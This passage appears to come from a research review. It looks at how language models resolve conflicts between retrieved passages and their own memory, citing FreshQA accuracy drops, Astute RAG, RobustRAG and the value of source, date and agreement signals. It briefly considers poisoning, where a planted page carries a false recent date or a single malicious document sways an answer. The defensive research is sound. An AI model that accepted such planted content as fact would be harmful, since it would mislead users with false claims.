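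Huang and colleagues' FreshQA results are consistent with this worry. With true passages, Llama scored 91.3% under the plain prompt but 69.3% with the confidence rule and 70.0% after CR-DPO. The 21-point drop with CR-DPO was that method's largest on any of the six datasets. GPT-4o mini fell from 96.3% to 82.7% with the explicit comparison but only to 93.7% with the warning. However, FreshQA mixes changing facts with stable ones, and the published scores don't separate them, so outdated memories may explain only part of the loss.

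Zeng and colleagues found a related problem when they tested Astute RAG, a method that has the model state its own knowledge and then reconcile it with the retrieved text. When Llama-2 didn't know the answer to a question and was given a short true passage, the method lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 72.9%. They attribute the drop to wrong answers that the model gives from memory in the first step. Their own method shows both answers when the passage and the model disagree. They suggest that users take the passage's answer when they want updated knowledge and the model's when they are worried about misinformation, but someone who asks who runs Twitter may not know which situation applies.

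### Source, date and agreement

The usual reply to the objection is to give the model more to go on than two conflicting answers.

A model can judge a passage partly by its source. For example, a company's statement about its own chief executive deserves more trust than an anonymous post. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work on source criticism and Credibility-Aware Generation, which trains models to weigh documents by credibility scores that someone must first assign. They doubt that information about sources is enough, because many online sources are anonymous and claims are relayed several times before they reach a page.

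A passage's date can help a model decide whether to defer to it, since a passage written after the model's training ended could report a change the model has missed. The date helps only if the model also has some idea of how often the fact changes, because a page from last week can still be wrong about the capital of France. The date should also come from the retrieval system, because anyone who plants a false page can put a recent date in its text.

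**Agreement between documents.** If nineteen passages say Paris and one says London, counting the answers would reveal the outlier. RobustRAG, another system that Huang and colleagues describe, answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which limits the effect of one malicious document. Wang and colleagues found that a single bad item has an outsized effect, which suggests that ordinary models could benefit from this approach. But just after a company changes its chief executive, most pages still name the old one, so a majority vote would give the outdated name. Copied errors can also create false agreement.

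Researchers have built systems that use source credibility and agreement, but mainly to handle misinformation. Huang and colleagues don't compare their methods with these systems, and their tests supply one passage at a time with no separate information about its source or date. Finetune-RAG supplies filenames but doesn't test whether the model uses them. RW-Steering scores almost the same with 95% bad content as with 5%, so it can't be relying on a majority vote.

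None of these four studies tests whether any of the three signals helps a model accept a true update while still rejecting a false claim. A suitable test would start with questions the model answers confidently. Some passages would report real changes from after its training, and others invented changes to the same kinds of facts, in the same style. Researchers could add or remove the date, the publisher and the supporting documents one at a time. If adding a signal raised accuracy on the real changes without a matching rise in acceptance of the invented ones, it would be helping the model judge the passage and not just making it more deferential.
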